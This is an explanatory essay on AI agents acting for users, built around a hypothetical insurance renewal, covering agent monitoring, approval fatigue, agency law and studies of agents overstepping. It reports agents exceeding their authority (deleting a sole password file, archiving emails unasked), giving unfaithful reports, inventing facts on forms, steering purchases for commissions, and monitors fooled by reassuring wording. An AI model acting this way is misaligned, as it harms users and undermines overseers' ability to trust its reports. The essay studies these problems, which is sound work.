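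Yang and colleagues got much better results with a newer model and a narrower task. Their program, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each one with the log. It looks for the kinds of error that the researchers had found in earlier cases. It detected 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, it detected 60 percent. Telling the monitor what to look for therefore makes a large difference. The test covered only programming, and as far as these studies show, nobody has yet made a comparable list of typical errors for insurance purchases.

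Kolt warns that AI monitors are susceptible to the same risks as the agents they monitor. Advani's results support this, since the wording that would reassure a customer also misled the judges. Kolt adds that a monitor may lead people to trust AI agents more, so its failure would have wider consequences. If Dana knew that a program had checked the agent's report, she would have even less reason to open the policy document, including when the program had missed something.

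Kolt also objects that monitoring identifies problems but doesn't prevent them. This is true of a check on a finished report, but some monitors now examine each action beforehand and can block it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one for the company's coding agent. The monitor automatically checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

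### What users do when asked for approval

Anthropic introduced the automated check because the older safeguard, asking the user before each step, worked badly. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described the problem as "approval fatigue," in which people who get many requests stop paying close attention to them. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

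Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

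The testers were working in an environment set up for the study and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a product to promote. It does report a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

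Approving requests without reading them carefully is understandable, because each one carries only a tiny chance of a serious error and careful reading interrupts the work. But when the agent instead presents a whole plan for approval, the same users reject 39 percent of plans. A plan may simply contain more to disagree with, but the figure suggests that people pay attention when they are asked to decide something that matters.

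One screen showing the flood exclusion next to the price might well have changed Dana's decision, whereas ten requests to approve ten web pages would probably achieve nothing. An automated check like Anthropic's would not replace that screen, because it looks for destructive or unauthorised actions, and buying a lawful policy within her budget is neither.

### Worse results that nobody notices

An AI agent can also report truthfully and stay within its permissions but still do worse than another agent would have. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment on this. The company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had AI agents trade the employees' belongings for them. A Claude model first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then bargained with one another for a week, without consulting anyone.

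Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time and used one for the actual exchange of goods. In two of the others, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus on average got sellers $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. In the most striking case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

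The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the deals made by Opus at 4.05 and those made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three.

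The experiment was small, and its participants were volunteers from an AI company. The rankings also compared whole collections of goods, and someone can reasonably prefer a collection with slightly worse prices. Yet the participants were better placed to notice a difference than most users, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets before they answered, while Dana sees the result of only one agent. The experiment also suggests that she couldn't make up for a weak agent by giving it firmer instructions. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on the prices it got, once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices set by sellers who gave that instruction.

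None of the four sources of information would have exposed the loss on the bike. A report of the $38 sale would have been true, the log would have shown an ordinary negotiation, and monitoring would have found nothing to flag. The seller needed to know what a better agent would have got for the same bike, which the record of a single sale doesn't include.

### Making AI agents more visible

This bears on Kolt's wider argument about the limits of monitoring. The speed and scale of AI agents now look like the smaller obstacle, because automated checks can work at the same speed, although they cost money and make mistakes. The harder problem is work whose quality nobody can readily judge. Kolt compares it to investment advice, where there may be no information or standard by which the client or anyone else could tell whether an adviser's decision is sound. Dana's renewal is easier to judge because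 an expert could compare her policy with others on the market, although someone has to make that comparison.

To improve visibility, Kolt draws on three measures that Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024): agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An agent identifier is a label that indicates when an AI agent is involved in an activity. Others have compared such labels to business registrations.

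Identifiers mostly help third parties. An insurer that received one with Dana's application would know that a program had filled in the answer about water damage, and might ask her to confirm it. The announcement at the start of Gemini's phone calls is a weak identifier, because the business can't use it to verify whose agent is calling or to trace the call later.

Companies have gone further with real-time monitoring. Besides Anthropic's check, OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, looking for signs of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that its users or developers did not intend. OpenAI learns a lot about its model this way, but a user learns something only if the company passes it on. Activity logs have the same limitation. Researchers have begun to build tools that link each claim in a report to the step in the log that supports it, and Smyth and colleagues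 cite two from 2026. Such links would let Dana check the one claim she cares about without reading the rest.

Kolt also supports wider access for outside auditors, including to the code and training data of the underlying models. Project Deal suggests a simpler audit that wouldn't need this access. An auditor could give the same hundred insurance renewals to several AI agents and publish the prices, the exclusions and the number of insurers each agent contacted. Dana could then compare her own result with the published ones, which no log of her own renewal would let her do. Deployers might train their agents to do well on the published cases, so the auditor would have to keep changing the cases.

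### The privacy cost of full logs

A log detailed enough to check an AI agent's work also contains a lot of information about the user. Dana's log would contain her address, payment details and claims history, along with anything the agent came across if it searched her email for the old policy. It might also contain information about other people, such as an insurer's employee who answered a call.

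Researchers who study agent sessions protect users' privacy through consent and redaction. Some of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed came from developers who had agreed to share them, and the team removed sensitive personal information from its records of what went wrong. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions used only accounts whose holders had agreed to the use of their data. In everyday use the user's position is weaker, because monitoring that protects her from the agent also lets the company behind it see more of her affairs. A deployer that earns commissions could use the same log to learn how much she is willing to pay.

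One answer is to keep less information. Holmstrom's result implies that only information about the agent's conduct is worth having. Dana's renewal might need only a short record of the insurers contacted, the statements made in her name, the exclusions and any payments to the deployer. The rest could be deleted after a few weeks. But people often learn which detail mattered only when something goes wrong. If there is a flood ten months later, a court may want to see the page on which the agent answered the question about water damage.

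Alternatively, Dana could hold the full log herself, encrypted so that the deployer can't read it without her permission. That would protect her privacy and preserve the evidence. But it would prevent the deployer from comparing thousands of renewals and noticing that its agent always stops after contacting two insurers. The deployer could still detect some of these patterns if users' devices sent it only counts, such as the number of insurers contacted.

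## Whether an AI system can be an agent in law

Even with better records of how the AI agent handled her renewal, Dana would not know whether anyone owed her a duty to handle it well or to mention the commission. A human broker acting as her agent would have owed her both duties, because agency is a fiduciary relationship. Whether she was owed them here depends largely on whether software can be an agent in the legal sense.

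### The argument against

The Restatement's definition of agency supports a short argument that it cannot:

1. Agency is a relationship between two persons, the principal and the agent.
2. Both must assent to it, and the agent must act under the principal's control.
3. An AI system is not a person and cannot assent.
4. A user and an AI system therefore have no agency relationship.

Under section 1.04(5) of the Restatement, a person is any human being, organisation, government body or other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A corporation qualifies without having a mind, so an AI system would qualify only if lawmakers had given it this capacity, whatever goes on inside the language model. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper that the legal scholar Inyoung Cheong has put online, points out that an AI system can't currently make an agreement of its own,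 own property or lose a licence.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, mention an odd way around this. Under the law of several US states, an AI system can operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is a legal person, so it could presumably be somebody's agent. But the company would then be the agent, and the AI system would only run it.

The objection that an AI system cannot assent to being an agent depends on the objection about personhood. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that a human agent, "unlike software", agrees to work under the principal's control. Yet courts judge assent by outward conduct. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court held a man to the written sale of his farm, although he claimed that he had meant it as a joke. By that standard, "I'll renew your policy now" sounds like assent, whatever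 happened inside the model. But courts look for signs of assent in order to hold somebody to a commitment, and as Gervais and Nay explain, there has to be a party who can bear it. If the only such party behind the AI agent's words is the deployer, then either the deployer has assented or nobody has.

Lack of user control is the weakest reason for denying that an AI system can be an agent in law. A user can change her instruction or stop the task, which gives her about as much control as a client has over a broker. *Agents Aren't Agents* objects that she shares control with the developer and the deployer, whose instructions can override hers. That is true, but a broker also has to follow his firm's rules. Shared control makes it harder to say whose agent an AI system would be, but it doesn't show that the system can't be anyone's agent.

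The argument succeeds, but only because AI systems lack a legal capacity that lawmakers could give them. It doesn't follow that Dana may disown what the program did or that the deployer owes her nothing.

### The AI agent as a tool

Perhaps the simplest view is that an AI agent is a tool, and that whatever it does is the act of the person or company using it. The main advantage of this view is that nobody can blame the machine. The legal scholar Eliza Mik comes close to it in a 2025 review of Kolt's article for the journal Jotwell. She sees AI agents as computer programs that don't always do as instructed, sometimes through the fault of the people who programmed or trained them, and sometimes through the fault of users who took no precautions.

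In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had promised a customer a cheaper bereavement fare, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family, than the airline's policy allowed. The Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. A company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Another law firm, Jones Walker, cautions on Mondaq that the case was a straightforward consumer dispute about a misrepresentation and that the decision does not bind US courts.

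The case was also easy because the chatbot worked for the airline and the customer was on the other side of the deal. Dana uses her AI agent to renew her insurance, while the deployer uses the same agent to earn commissions. If the agent is Dana's tool, she told the insurer that the house had no history of water damage, just as if she had ticked the wrong box herself. Her complaint against the deployer would then be that of a customer who bought a bad product. If the agent is the deployer's tool, the deployer made the statement. Calling the agent a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is, so a court would need some further principle to decide.

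Mik also notes that Kolt regards AI agents as actors, and sees a difficulty in deciding when a tool becomes one and whether autonomy is a matter of degree. A defender of the tool view can reply that the boundary makes no difference, because somebody chose to use the program either way. That reply is convincing against a company in Air Canada's position, but less so against Dana, who could not have known what her tool would write on the form.

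### Agency law as an analogy

The argument against agency doesn't affect Kolt's position, because Kolt uses agency law only as a guide to the problems of delegation, which remain when a program does the work. The legal rules on authority, loyalty and disclosure provide a useful list of what to check. In Dana's case, going through that list would bring up the commission and the flood exclusion. But a judge can't decide from an analogy who should pay the $10,000.

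*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the analogy also does harm. Consumers may believe that an AI agent owes them what a human agent would, and lawmakers that agency law can solve problems it wasn't made for. Agency law restrains people who are tempted to put themselves first and who fear losing money, freedom or their reputation, whereas a program has nothing to lose. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on rules from trainers, hosts, deployers and users, so it can't give any one of them undivided loyalty. The paper argues that undivided loyalty would be undesirable anyway, because it would make the agent an "AI henchman" that obeys even illegal or harmful orders.

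The point about deterrence is right, but the henchman point seems weaker. A human agent's loyalty doesn't extend to breaking the law for the principal, as the paper acknowledges. A developer's rule against helping with fraud and a deployer's rule to prefer insurers that pay a commission both override the user, but only the commission rule conflicts with loyalty in the ordinary sense and gives Dana a reason to complain.

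Mik doubts that words like "loyalty" and "conflict of interest" make sense for software. She suggests that the real problem may be a badly defined objective, a sloppy prompt or bad programming. This is a sensible correction if the AI agent overlooked the cheaper insurers because of a bug. It is less convincing if the agent reliably steers customers to the insurer that pays its deployer a commission, because that program has no bug and may be very well written. The conflict of interest is the deployer's, and it is fair to call the deployer disloyal even if the word makes no sense for the program.

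### Agency law as a specification

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also think that applying agency law directly to AI agents is a mistake. They instead treat it as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for ways to build software that meets it. Liability discourages a human agent from misbehaving, but an engineer can sometimes make an AI agent's misbehaviour impossible. One way is through an API (application programming interface), the fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. For example, an insurer's API could reject any application until the homeowner had personally confirmed the answer about water damage.

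Developers mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which leaves out the loyalty that the law requires of human agents. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it for $450 because its deployer has a deal with that seller. The AI agent was arguably helpful, told no lie and did nothing dangerous, but a human agent who did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai propose training models to be loyal as well, and to tell third parties whom they are acting for. Desai and Riedl also want AI agents to explain their actions, sometimes beforehand, so that users can prevent or reverse a mistake.

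This is the most practical of the proposals, and it could have prevented Dana's dispute. She would have corrected the statement about the house and seen the commission before she had a policy. It would help her less after the flood. A deployer that earns commissions has a reason to leave loyalty out of its specification, and good engineering advice doesn't oblige it to include it. Riedl and Desai suggest that agency law may help to settle who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its authority, but someone would first have to turn the specification into a legal duty.

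### Attribution without status

Gervais and Nay try to explain how courts could hold people and companies responsible for what AI agents do without giving the agents themselves legal standing. They call an AI system a "phantom agent" because its acts have legal effects but it can't bear responsibility. They separate three layers of the problem. Status concerns whether something is a legal person with rights. Attribution concerns whose act or intention a piece of conduct counts as. Governance covers liability rules, regulation and insurance.

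Their case rests on how courts already treat intention. Judges infer it from what people do, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Statutes on electronic contracting let a program form a contract although no human reviews it at the time. In each instance, Gervais and Nay argue, courts are using intention to decide who should bear a consequence. So a court can ask whether it should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one particular purpose, without asking whether the system really intends anything. They offer five factors for this:

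| Factor | Dana's renewal |
|---|---|
| Autonomy: how far the conduct went beyond what a human directed | Far. Dana set a price limit, and the AI agent chose the insurer and described her house |
| Goal persistence: whether the system adapts to obstacles and keeps to its objective | Unclear without an action log |
| Reliance: whether its design predictably leads people to trust it | Yes, if the deployer promoted it as able to handle renewals |
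| Opacity: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour | Considerable, as nothing shows how the subagent worked |
| Context: whether the field is high-risk or the users are vulnerable | Probably high-risk, since Gervais and Nay include finance |

They support the factors on autonomy and persistence with two experiments. In fifty trials, an AI agent had to set up a working server program despite missing software, failed permissions and corrupted settings. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, pairs of AI agents always reached a deal. They also invented budget ceilings and cost limits that nobody had given them, which is worryingly similar to an AI agent inventing a dry history for Dana's house. The evidence is weak because Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code designed and ran the experiments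 and did the initial evaluation of the results, with little human steering. The five factors are also only a proposal, and Jones Walker points out that they are not yet elements of a recognised legal test.

Attributing conduct to a program does not seem to make it a legal person, though one could object that a court that calls a program's conduct intentional is treating it much like one. Gervais and Nay argue that personhood applies across the whole of the law, whereas attribution works one doctrine at a time. A finding that matters for a negligence claim would not make the program capable of committing a crime or owning a house. People and companies also remain responsible, much as an employer is responsible for an employee's conduct at work. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a US appeals court treated the recommendations of TikTok's algorithm as the company's own expressive conduct, and nobody took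 this to mean that the algorithm was a person.

A larger problem is that the factors help a court decide whether to treat the false statement as intentional, but not whose intention it was. If it was Dana's, the theory treats someone who never saw the form as having lied on it. Gervais and Nay say that greater autonomy should usually shift the risk to the principal, because the principal is often better placed than the other side to understand the system. That is persuasive for a company that sends an AI agent to negotiate with its suppliers. But Dana understands the system no better than the insurer does, and much less well than the deployer. In a consumer case, their reason seems to favour attributing more of the conduct to the deployer. They accept that responsibility should follow what each party controls. Developers shape the system, deployers choose the safeguards, and users decide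 how far to rely on the system.

### Making the AI system a person

A legislature could also remove the obstacle by making AI systems legal persons. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, defend a limited version of this. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants for practical reasons, and they think it can grant some without the others. An AI system that makes contracts might get only those needed for others to sanction it.

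Gervais and Nay mainly object that personhood is "a blunt instrument". It brings in assumptions about rights, duties and moral standing that the law doesn't need in order to regulate what AI systems do. This objection is weaker against the version that Leibo and colleagues defend, since a society could leave out the parts of personhood it doesn't want. Gervais and Nay add that personhood may move blame away from the people who still control the system, and that an AI system can "shape shift" into a different person.

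Under such a law, Dana could sue the AI agent itself. But she would collect nothing unless it had money, and the deployer would have a strong incentive to leave it with none. A legislature could solve this problem by requiring every AI agent to carry insurance. But it could instead require deployers to insure themselves, which would give Dana the same protection without creating a new kind of legal person.

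### The company as the real agent

The argument that AI systems can't be agents in law doesn't apply to companies, because a company is a legal person that can agree to act for someone and take instructions. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of LitAI, an invented literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. The AI agent can't be the author's agent in law. It can't be LitAI's subagent either, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put her interests before LitAI's. The agent in law must therefore be LitAI, which is fully responsible for whatever its AI agents do. The paper contrasts this with an airline's own booking agent, which at best acts for the airline, even if a customer finds it very helpful. The customer is the third party.

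LitAI is an easy example because literary agencies already are agents. Dana's deployer might say in its terms of service that it only supplies software. Under section 1.02 of the Restatement, the parties' own label doesn't settle whether the company is her agent. A court would look at whether the company had agreed to act on her behalf and under her control. Control is more doubtful, because Dana can't tell the company how to run its service or which insurers to sign deals with. But a broker's clients direct only the broker's work on their own affairs, and Dana could do that here.

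The closest court ruling is in *Mobley v. Workday*, a hiring dispute. Workday sells software that screens job applications. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none of them. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after applying. Mobley, an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression, claimed that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. He sued Workday rather than the employers, under federal statutes that apply to employers but define "employer" to include "any agent" of one.

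Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. If the allegations were true, employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty. The maker of the spreadsheet is not an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes between delegating a function to software and delegating it to a human being. She also worried that, without agency liability, nobody would appear to be liable for intentional discrimination if a vendor built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and hid this from the employers.

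The judge allowed Mobley's claims of disparate impact to proceed, which alleged that the software put protected groups at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts to show that Workday intended this result. She also rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it screens applicants but doesn't find them.

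The agent in the ruling is Workday, a company, though readers sometimes take the ruling to mean that AI can be an agent. Judge Lin was also interpreting the word "agent" in anti-discrimination statutes, where the test is which function the employer handed over. The Restatement's test is instead assent and control. The judge noted that nobody had alleged that customers tightly controlled Workday, and treated this as a reason for holding Workday liable separately. But under the Restatement, a lack of control would count against there being an agency at all.

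No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to sue together (Akin, *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, 2025). In June 2026 she allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law to proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She then refused Workday an immediate appeal on the federal age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

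More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. Hoff (2026) reports in *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge not to let them proceed as a group. Workday also opposes a class action that could cover millions, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. It argues that the applicants have not shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers, a fact the agent theory depends on. Judge Lin plans a hearing on the class action for March 2027.

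A court taking the same approach to Dana's deployer would ask what she had handed over. She left it to the deployer's service to choose an insurer and complete the form, and the service did both. That is a broker's work, which favours treating the deployer as her agent, with a broker's duty to tell her about the commission and the flood exclusion. If a company had only sold her a program to run on her own computer, and had played no further part in the renewal, it would look much more like the maker of the spreadsheet.

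## Authority: what an instruction allows the agent to do

Even if a court treated the deployer as Dana's agent, it would still have to decide what she had allowed. She had asked for a renewal under $1,200 and said nothing about floods or subagents. Actual authority is the power a principal has really given an agent, and here it depends on what Dana and the agent communicated to each other. What the insurer could assume about the agent's authority (apparent authority) and whether Dana approved the purchase afterwards (ratification) are separate questions.

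### Express and implied authority

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the agent to take that action. The belief must rest on something the principal said or did. A sincere but unreasonable belief is not enough, nor is a good idea that the principal gave no sign of wanting. Because only the moment of acting counts, the later flood doesn't make an authorised purchase unauthorised.

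Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law textbook, divides actual authority into express authority, which covers what the principal told the agent to do, and implied authority, which covers whatever else is "necessary or incidental" to it. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but may not sell a house. Dana's AI agent had express authority to renew the insurance policy for under $1,200, and implied authority to request quotes and fill in an application, because buying insurance requires both.

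Under Section 2.02, if the agent knows that the principal gives a word a special meaning, that meaning applies. Otherwise the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, considering the circumstances and the agent's fiduciary duty. If Dana had told her AI agent last spring how worried she was about the river, that would be part of the circumstances. The fiduciary duty matters most when an instruction is vague. DeMott, quoted by Kolt, explains that an agent may not exploit a gap in its instructions for its own benefit or a third party's without the principal's consent. For example, a broker couldn't choose a reading because it earned him a commission.

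Authority to sign a contract does not extend to every term in it. In one of the textbook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, Paul's enemy from junior high school, slips in a clause requiring arbitration of any claim over the old bullying. Adam has authority to buy the books but not to give up Paul's right to a trial over an unrelated matter. In a similar real case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), the court held that a tax and estate lawyer lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with his client's hospital admission form.

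Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who tells an agent to spend up to $100 to send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service charges $75. If the mail has been unreliable lately, the agent may reasonably choose UPS, because the limit leaves room for judgment. If the agent spends $150 without the authority to do so, it owes the principal the extra $50.

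Authority can also lapse without anyone saying so. Under section 3.09, it ends when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose Dana accepts an offer on her house the day after she gives the instruction, and an email about the sale is in the inbox the AI agent is searching for her old policy. A human agent who saw that email could not simply buy a year's cover.

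### Ability and permission

An AI agent may need access to an inbox, a payment card and several passwords, and this access usually lets it do more than the task requires. Kolt takes the general point from Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, who observed that people entrusted with power can also use it for unauthorized purposes. For example, a house-sitter who is given a key to water the plants could also use it to host a party.

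In older software, what an account can do and what it is authorized to do often coincide, because the system either lets it delete files or doesn't. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents receive their authority largely through ordinary language, which is rarely so clear. In the paper's opening example, Emily asks an AI agent to look through her inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. It gives her a list, but by then it has archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. She has lost nothing of value, but the agent exceeded its authority because she had asked only for suggestions.

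Narrower access would help. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends giving AI agents their own accounts instead of a person's credentials, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026). Dana's AI agent could have had a card limited to $1,200 and access to only one folder.

But permissions are too coarse to reproduce what a person meant. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised an AI agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these actions. The other seven went too far; in one, for example, the agent read the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The researchers sorted actions by whether they spent money, sent or published something,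 deleted something, or opened private information. The first three categories each contained both required and excessive actions. Blocking all spending would therefore have stopped required actions, while allowing it would have let excessive purchases through.

### Why instructions are always incomplete

Dana could try writing a better instruction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why this would only partly solve the problem. Nobody can write the ideal contract that economists imagine, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. People overlook some situations and decide that others aren't worth the effort of drafting. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to verify. Even a simple order for peas at a fixed price leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People also leave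 gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, so gaps are routine and mostly unavoidable. Dana's instruction illustrates several of these reasons. She didn't think of floods, and listing every risk she wanted covered would have taken an evening. "Good cover" is also hard to define, and she couldn't say how much extra she would pay for it until she saw some quotes. The legal scholar Sitkoff (2013) adds that people can rarely give instructions even for all the contingencies they foresee.

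Incomplete contracts between people still work because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Its reward depends only on the boxes, so if someone later puts a vase in its path, it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract also mentions only boxes will walk around the vase. She knows that the contract has implied terms, and that she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind if she broke the vase. A general rule such as "change as little as possible" wouldn't give the robot the same understanding, because breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment.

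The robot in this example knew only its reward. A modern language model has learned from a lot of writing about what people want, and Riedl and Desai think training models to follow instructions has also made them better at inferring what a request leaves out. Dana's AI agent could probably have explained, if asked, why homeowners worry about floods, but unlike the mover, it has nothing to lose.

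Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite the result from economics that when an agent has several tasks and only some are measurable, strong rewards for those can draw effort away from the rest. Teachers who earn more when test scores rise, for example, may neglect to teach creative problem-solving. This result may apply to Dana's request, in which only the price came with a number. If developers reward AI agents in training for results that are easy to check, the agents may learn to meet the price limit and neglect the cover. This is a conjecture about Dana's case, but it would explain why a capable model might fail to use information it has.

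Whether the AI agent had authority to accept the flood exclusion depends mostly on what Dana meant by "renew", and the old policy is the best guide to that. If it covered floods, a reasonable agent would infer that she wanted to keep that cover, so the AI agent had no authority to give it up without asking. The exclusion would then be like the clause in Paul's book contract, but even easier to notice because it concerns the main purpose of the purchase. If the old policy also excluded floods, the purchase was probably within the agent's authority, even though a good broker would have mentioned the gap. The case is hardest if the old policy covered floods but no insurer now offers such cover for under $1,200. Dana's express limit then conflicts with her implied wish to keep flood cover, and the agent can't tell which matters more to her.

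### When an AI agent should ask

In such a case the obvious solution is to ask. Kolt notes that agency law sometimes obliges an agent to seek clarification, but also that doing so costs the principal something and reduces the value of delegating. Let q be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and c the cost of the question to the user, including any delay. The agent should ask if

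q × L > c

Suppose the AI agent guesses that Dana can do without flood cover. If there is a 30 percent chance that this is wrong, and a wrong guess makes the policy worth $200 less to her, asking saves her $60 on average. If she values her time at $30 an hour and needs two minutes to answer, the question costs her $1. Asking which of two payment dates she prefers also costs $1, but if the agent's guess has a 50 percent chance of being wrong and a wrong guess costs her only $1, asking saves her just 50 cents on average. Thirty such questions would take an hour, and she might as well renew the policy herself. Approval fatigue might also set in before the agent asked about flood cover.

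The AI agent has to estimate q, and an overconfident agent will put it near zero. Kolt therefore supports research on "humble" agents, which are uncertain about what their principals want. An agent that is certain Dana wants the cheapest policy has no reason to consult her, but one that assigns a 30 percent probability to her wanting her old cover does, because her answer might change its choice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the results in this area as mainly theoretical. Language models don't normally calculate explicit probabilities about their users' goals before each step, so developers have to train them to ask at the right moments or build the questions into the surrounding software.

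The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of its humility. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether an AI system's willingness to seek human input could show how closely its goals match the user's. They warn that a strategic system could ask only where it expects the user to agree. Even without such a strategy, an agent might ask Dana three questions about payment dates and leave Dana feeling well consulted, though nobody had mentioned floods.

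Spending limits and required confirmation before irreversible steps don't depend on the agent's estimate of q. A spending limit wouldn't have helped Dana, though, and confirmation could have helped only if the screen had shown the flood exclusion.

### How often AI agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which an AI agent went beyond its instructions, and developed them into 286 test tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work. For each task they specified in advance what counted as finishing the job and which actions would exceed the authority the user had given, but left those actions technically possible. A simulated user was available throughout to answer questions and refuse improper proposals, but never volunteered what the limits were.

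Four models, each run at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 attempts. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for the best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6 percent for the worst, which used GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.1 percent at high effort and 19.3 percent at low effort.

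In matched tasks, the agents overstepped about as often when overstepping would do direct harm (17.9 percent) as when it wouldn't (20.8 percent). They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent). Developers have worked hard to protect agents against malicious instructions, but this work does not seem to carry over fully to cases where the user was vague.

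Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that didn't. This is consistent with asking being helpful, but the tasks or models that led to more questions may also have been safer for other reasons. The overall rate doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures. But they counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so the rate leaves out any other overstepping.

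Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested how much the wording of an instruction affects whether agents take overeager actions. They counted an action as overeager if it fell outside what the user had authorised and either changed something or read sensitive data. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a messy folder that contains obvious rubbish and an old file that is the only copy of the company's passwords. Three of the four products they tested deleted that file.

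Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped in the paired scenarios when the instruction included a paragraph stating what the agent could touch. When Qu and colleagues removed that paragraph and changed nothing else, it overstepped in 17.1 percent of them. Clear limits evidently work, but the researchers suspect that the paragraph led the agent to check its actions against the text and stop working out the limits for itself. If so, a detailed instruction protects a user only against the dangers she thought of, which in Dana's case did not include floods.

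The software around the model mattered even more. OpenHands, a framework that tends to stop and ask before continuing, had overstepping rates between 0.2 and 4.5 percent, depending on the model. Rates for the three more permissive products ranged from 5.4 to 27.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.1 to 27.7 percent depending only on the framework. These rates don't take into account whether the agent finished the job, so we can't tell from them how much useful work the user lost to the extra caution. But the differences between frameworks show that the deployer, who chooses the framework, can do a lot to reduce overstepping without waiting for a better model.

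### Three test cases

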